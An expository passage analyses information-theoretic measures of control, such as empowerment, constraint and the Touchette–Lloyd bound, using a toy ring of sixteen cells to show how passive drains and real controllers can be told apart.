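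A modeller can also find control where there is none. In another of the simulations, an outside schedule determines the next state and what the agent does has no effect, so the agent's empowerment is zero. But if the modeller wrongly lists the schedule as the agent's action, the calculation gives 1 bit.

The calculation can't reveal this mistake, because it starts from a list of actions that the modeller has supplied. Tsiokos lists this as a limitation, since the simulations assume which variables the agent controls and don't discover them. For the tram, an experiment would reveal the mistake. If the passenger tossed a coin before each junction and tried to make the tram turn accordingly, the tram's turns would be unrelated to the coin tosses.

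## What do the measures say about a drain and a controller with the same result?

A drain and a controller can score the same on every measure that uses only where things start and end. Telling them apart requires knowing how the result depends on the machine's actions.

A small artificial example, constructed for this comparison, shows this exactly. Sixteen cells, numbered 0 to 15, form a ring. A token starts on any of them with equal probability, so its position has 4 bits of entropy. A machine called a shifter then moves it A cells forward:

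Y = X + A mod 16,

where X is the starting cell, Y is the final cell, and "mod 16" means that the count starts again at 0 after 15. Moving 3 cells back is therefore the same as moving 13 forward. Five processes act on the token:

- Random shifts: a wheel of fortune picks A, regardless of where the token is.
- A funnel: the floor slopes so that the token slides to cell X mod 4, whatever A is. Cells 1, 5, 9 and 13 all lead to cell 1.
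- A drain: the token falls into cell 0, whatever A is.
- A full controller: it sees the token's cell and sets A = −X, which brings the token to cell 0.
- A half-sighted controller: it sees only which quarter of the ring the token is in (0–3, 4–7, 8–11 or 12–15) and moves it back by 0, 4, 8 or 12 cells.

| Process | Possible final cells | Constraint against random shifts | Best blind reduction, B | Information between start and action |
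|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shifts | 16 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Funnel | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits | none needed |
| Drain | 1 | 4 bits | 4 bits | none needed |
| Full controller | 1 | 4 bits | 0 bits | 4 bits |
| Half-sighted controller | 4 | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

### Counting

The drain plays the part of Filan's bottle cap, and its constraint equals the full controller's. The funnel and the half-sighted controller also tie.

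Even a more detailed record of where the token finishes from each start is identical for the drain and the full controller, and for the funnel and the half-sighted controller. For example, a token that starts on cell 13 ends on cell 0 with either machine in the first pair and on cell 1 with either machine in the second. Entropy, KL divergence from the baseline and effective information depend only on this record, so they can't distinguish the machines in a pair either. Ranking the cells from best to worst doesn't help, because both machines in a pair always achieve the same rank.

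### Using information about the start

Column B shows how much a process could narrow the token's future without observing the token's position. The shifter, like the caretaker's wheel, never sends two positions to the same place, so its B is zero. The funnel merges each group of four cells into one, so its B is 2 bits. The drain merges all sixteen cells into one, so its B is 4 bits.

By the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, the action must carry at least as much information about the start as the entropy reduction minus B. This minimum is 4 bits for the full controller, 2 for the half-sighted one, and zero for the funnel and the drain. Both controllers use exactly the minimum. Touchette and Lloyd found the same for a controller that moves an object on a continuous line and measures only which interval of a grid the object is in. It applies the shift that would take the middle of that interval to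 the target, and each bit it measures removes one bit of uncertainty.

A tester can tell the drain from the full controller by jamming the shifter at one setting. The token can then end on any of the sixteen cells with the controller, but it still ends on cell 0 with the drain.

The theorem also separates the contributions when a machine combines both kinds of narrowing. Suppose the token goes through the shifter and then slides down the funnel, so that Y = (X + A) mod 4. An operator who sees only the remainder of X after division by 4 has 2 bits of information and can always bring the token to cell 0. The total reduction is 4 bits. The funnel could have provided 2 of them without the operator, so the operator must have provided at least the other 2.

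The test can miss a process that uses information. If an operator at the drain watches the token and sets A = −X every time, the action has 4 bits of mutual information with the start. But the token would have reached cell 0 anyway, so the theorem sets no positive minimum. The table therefore lists the information for the drain as "none needed" instead of zero.

A more basic difficulty is that the test needs a boundary between the process and the thing it acts on. If someone seals the controller and the shifter in a box, the box sends every start to cell 0, just as the drain does. An outsider who treats the box as a single object would calculate a B of 4 bits and find no evidence of a controller. The information test therefore identifies a controller only if the tester can tell which part is the action, or can at least jam it.

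Opening the box might also reveal a record of where the token started. The full controller's setting is −X, so anyone who reads it can work out the starting cell. The half-sighted controller's setting shows which quarter the token started in, and the token's final cell shows where in that quarter. The drain has no such setting, and if the underlying physics is reversible, its 4 bits pass into the surroundings instead.

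### Giving the machines a target

We can now add a dial with sixteen positions, one for each target cell g. The full controller sets A = g − X, which always brings the token to g, so the channel from the dial to the final cell has a capacity of 4 bits. The drain's capacity is zero because the token falls into cell 0 wherever the dial points.

When all sixteen targets are equally likely, this is close to the goal revelation in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, except that goal revelation is defined for an observer who knows the starting cell. The two differ for the half-sighted controller, which sets A to g minus 0, 4, 8 or 12, depending on the quarter. The token then ends on one of the four cells from g to g + 3. The final cell alone gives 2 bits of information about the target, but an observer who also knows the starting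 cell can work out the target exactly and gets all 4 bits.

The paper also separates two ways a target can fail to show up in the result. Different targets may lead to the same behaviour, as when the drain's dial is not connected to anything. Or different behaviours may lead to the same result, as when the dial turns the shifter's lever but the token falls into the drain anyway. All 4 bits are lost in either case.

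Two more machines show what the target test leaves out. One is a badly calibrated controller that always lands one cell past its target. The other is a movable drain, whose hole opens under whichever cell the dial indicates. The table lists how much information the final cell alone gives about the target when all targets are equally likely.

| Machine | Final cell | Information about the target | Hits the target | Information about the start needed |
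|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | 0 | 0 bits | 1 time in 16 | none |
| Full controller | g | 4 bits | always | 4 bits |
| Half-sighted controller | g to g + 3 | 2 bits | 1 time in 4 | 2 bits |
| Badly calibrated controller | g + 1 | 4 bits | never | 4 bits |
| Movable drain | g | 4 bits | always | none |

Like the two buttons with crossed wires, the badly calibrated controller gets the maximum score even though it always misses its target, so success needs a separate check.

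However, hits alone would be a poor substitute for the full record. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge* derives a lower bound from the hit rate. This bound is 4 bits for the full controller, but only 0.26 bits for the half-sighted one and 0.09 bits for the badly calibrated one. The last value is above zero because never hitting the target also departs from chance.

The movable drain is the more serious problem. In *Prediction and Empowerment*, Csaky (2026) distinguishes identifying a hidden state from overwriting it, and proves that an agent can have any number of bits of empowerment while learning nothing about the state it started from. The movable drain, for example, has 4 bits of empowerment and passes the target test as well as the full controller does, although it never observes the token.

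In the shifter, by contrast, the controller must observe the token to control the target. For any fixed target, the entropy of the final cell can fall below 4 bits by at most the amount of information the action contains about the start. So if the final cell gives 3 bits of information about the dial, the controller must use at least 3 bits of information about the token, on average. A dial that sets the shift directly, with no observation of the token, gives no control over the final cell, because the random start completely hides its effect.

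Being easy to retarget is also a weak requirement on its own. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) formally defines retargetable rules and contrasts them with a "stubborn" rule that chooses the same option for every setting, as the ordinary drain does. But the definition also includes a simple switch that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses one option if the number is 1 and another if it is not. This switch can be retargeted by changing the number.

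### Pushing the token

Suppose the token has reached cell 0, and someone pushes it to cell 5 and lets the machine act again. The drain and the full controller both return it to cell 0, while a random shift would return it there one time in sixteen. Both are optimizing systems by the definition in *The ground of optimization*, and both go from a basin of sixteen cells to a target of one.

The funnel and the half-sighted controller also recover in the same way as each other, but less precisely. If someone pushes the token from cell 2 to cell 7, both return it to the first four cells, but to cell 3 rather than cell 2.

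A push between the controller's reading and its shift does distinguish the drain from the controller, and the drain keeps the higher constraint. Suppose the full controller reads the token's position as 5 and sets a shift of 11 cells, but someone nudges the token to cell 6 before the shift. The token then ends on cell 1. If every move includes a nudge of one cell back, one cell forward or none, with equal probability, the controller leaves three possible final cells and its constraint falls to 2.4 bits. The drain's constraint remains 4 bits. A push test therefore detects a tendency to return to a target, which may be stronger in a machine that doesn't measure the token's position than in one that does.

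### Reversing the shifter

Finally, suppose someone rewires the shifter so that it moves the token backwards:

Y = X − A mod 16.

If the controller keeps its old rule, A = −X, the token ends on cell 2X mod 16. Two starting cells lead to each even cell; for example, cells 3 and 11 both lead to cell 6. That leaves eight possible outcomes, or 3 bits, so the constraint drops from 4 bits to 1. A controller that adapts changes its rule to A = X and still brings the token to cell 0 every time.

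After the reversal, the old rule carries as much information about the start as before but uses it less effectively. Touchette and Lloyd define a controller's efficiency as the entropy reduction it gains over blind control, divided by the information it gathers. The reversal lowers this efficiency from 1 to 1/4.

Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the controller that adapts is an agent, but the one with the fixed rule is not. They treat reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards, much as they treat the thermostat and its designers. The training process counts as an agent, but the frozen policy it produces usually doesn't.

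A controller needs evidence to adapt, but if it knows the shifter must be either normal or reversed, one move is usually enough to tell which. If it starts on cell 0 or 8, however, the old rule takes it to cell 0 in either case, so one first move in eight provides no evidence.

The drain also brings the token to cell 0 after the reversal, because it doesn't depend on the shifter. The final cell alone therefore can't distinguish it from the controller that adapts. To tell them apart, the tester has to check whether the actions changed or alter something the drain depends on. For example, if the floor is tilted so that everything slides into cell 5, the drain will not bring the token back to cell 0.

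The number of moves also matters. With the reversed shifter, the fixed controller's rule doubles the cell number on each move. If the controller gets four moves, a token on cell 3 goes to cells 6, 12, 8 and then 0, the old target, and every other start also leads to cell 0 by the fourth move. Reaching the target with this wrong rule is wasteful, because the controller reads 10 bits (4, 3, 2 and 1 on successive moves) to remove 4.

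*Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) notes that the Touchette–Lloyd theorem covers only a single step. Applied to these moves one at a time, it requires only 1 bit per move, so it wouldn't show how much the controller was reading.

This late success happens only because 16 is a power of two. On a ring of 17 cells, doubling never sends two cells to the same place, so the old rule would leave all 17 outcomes possible after any number of moves.
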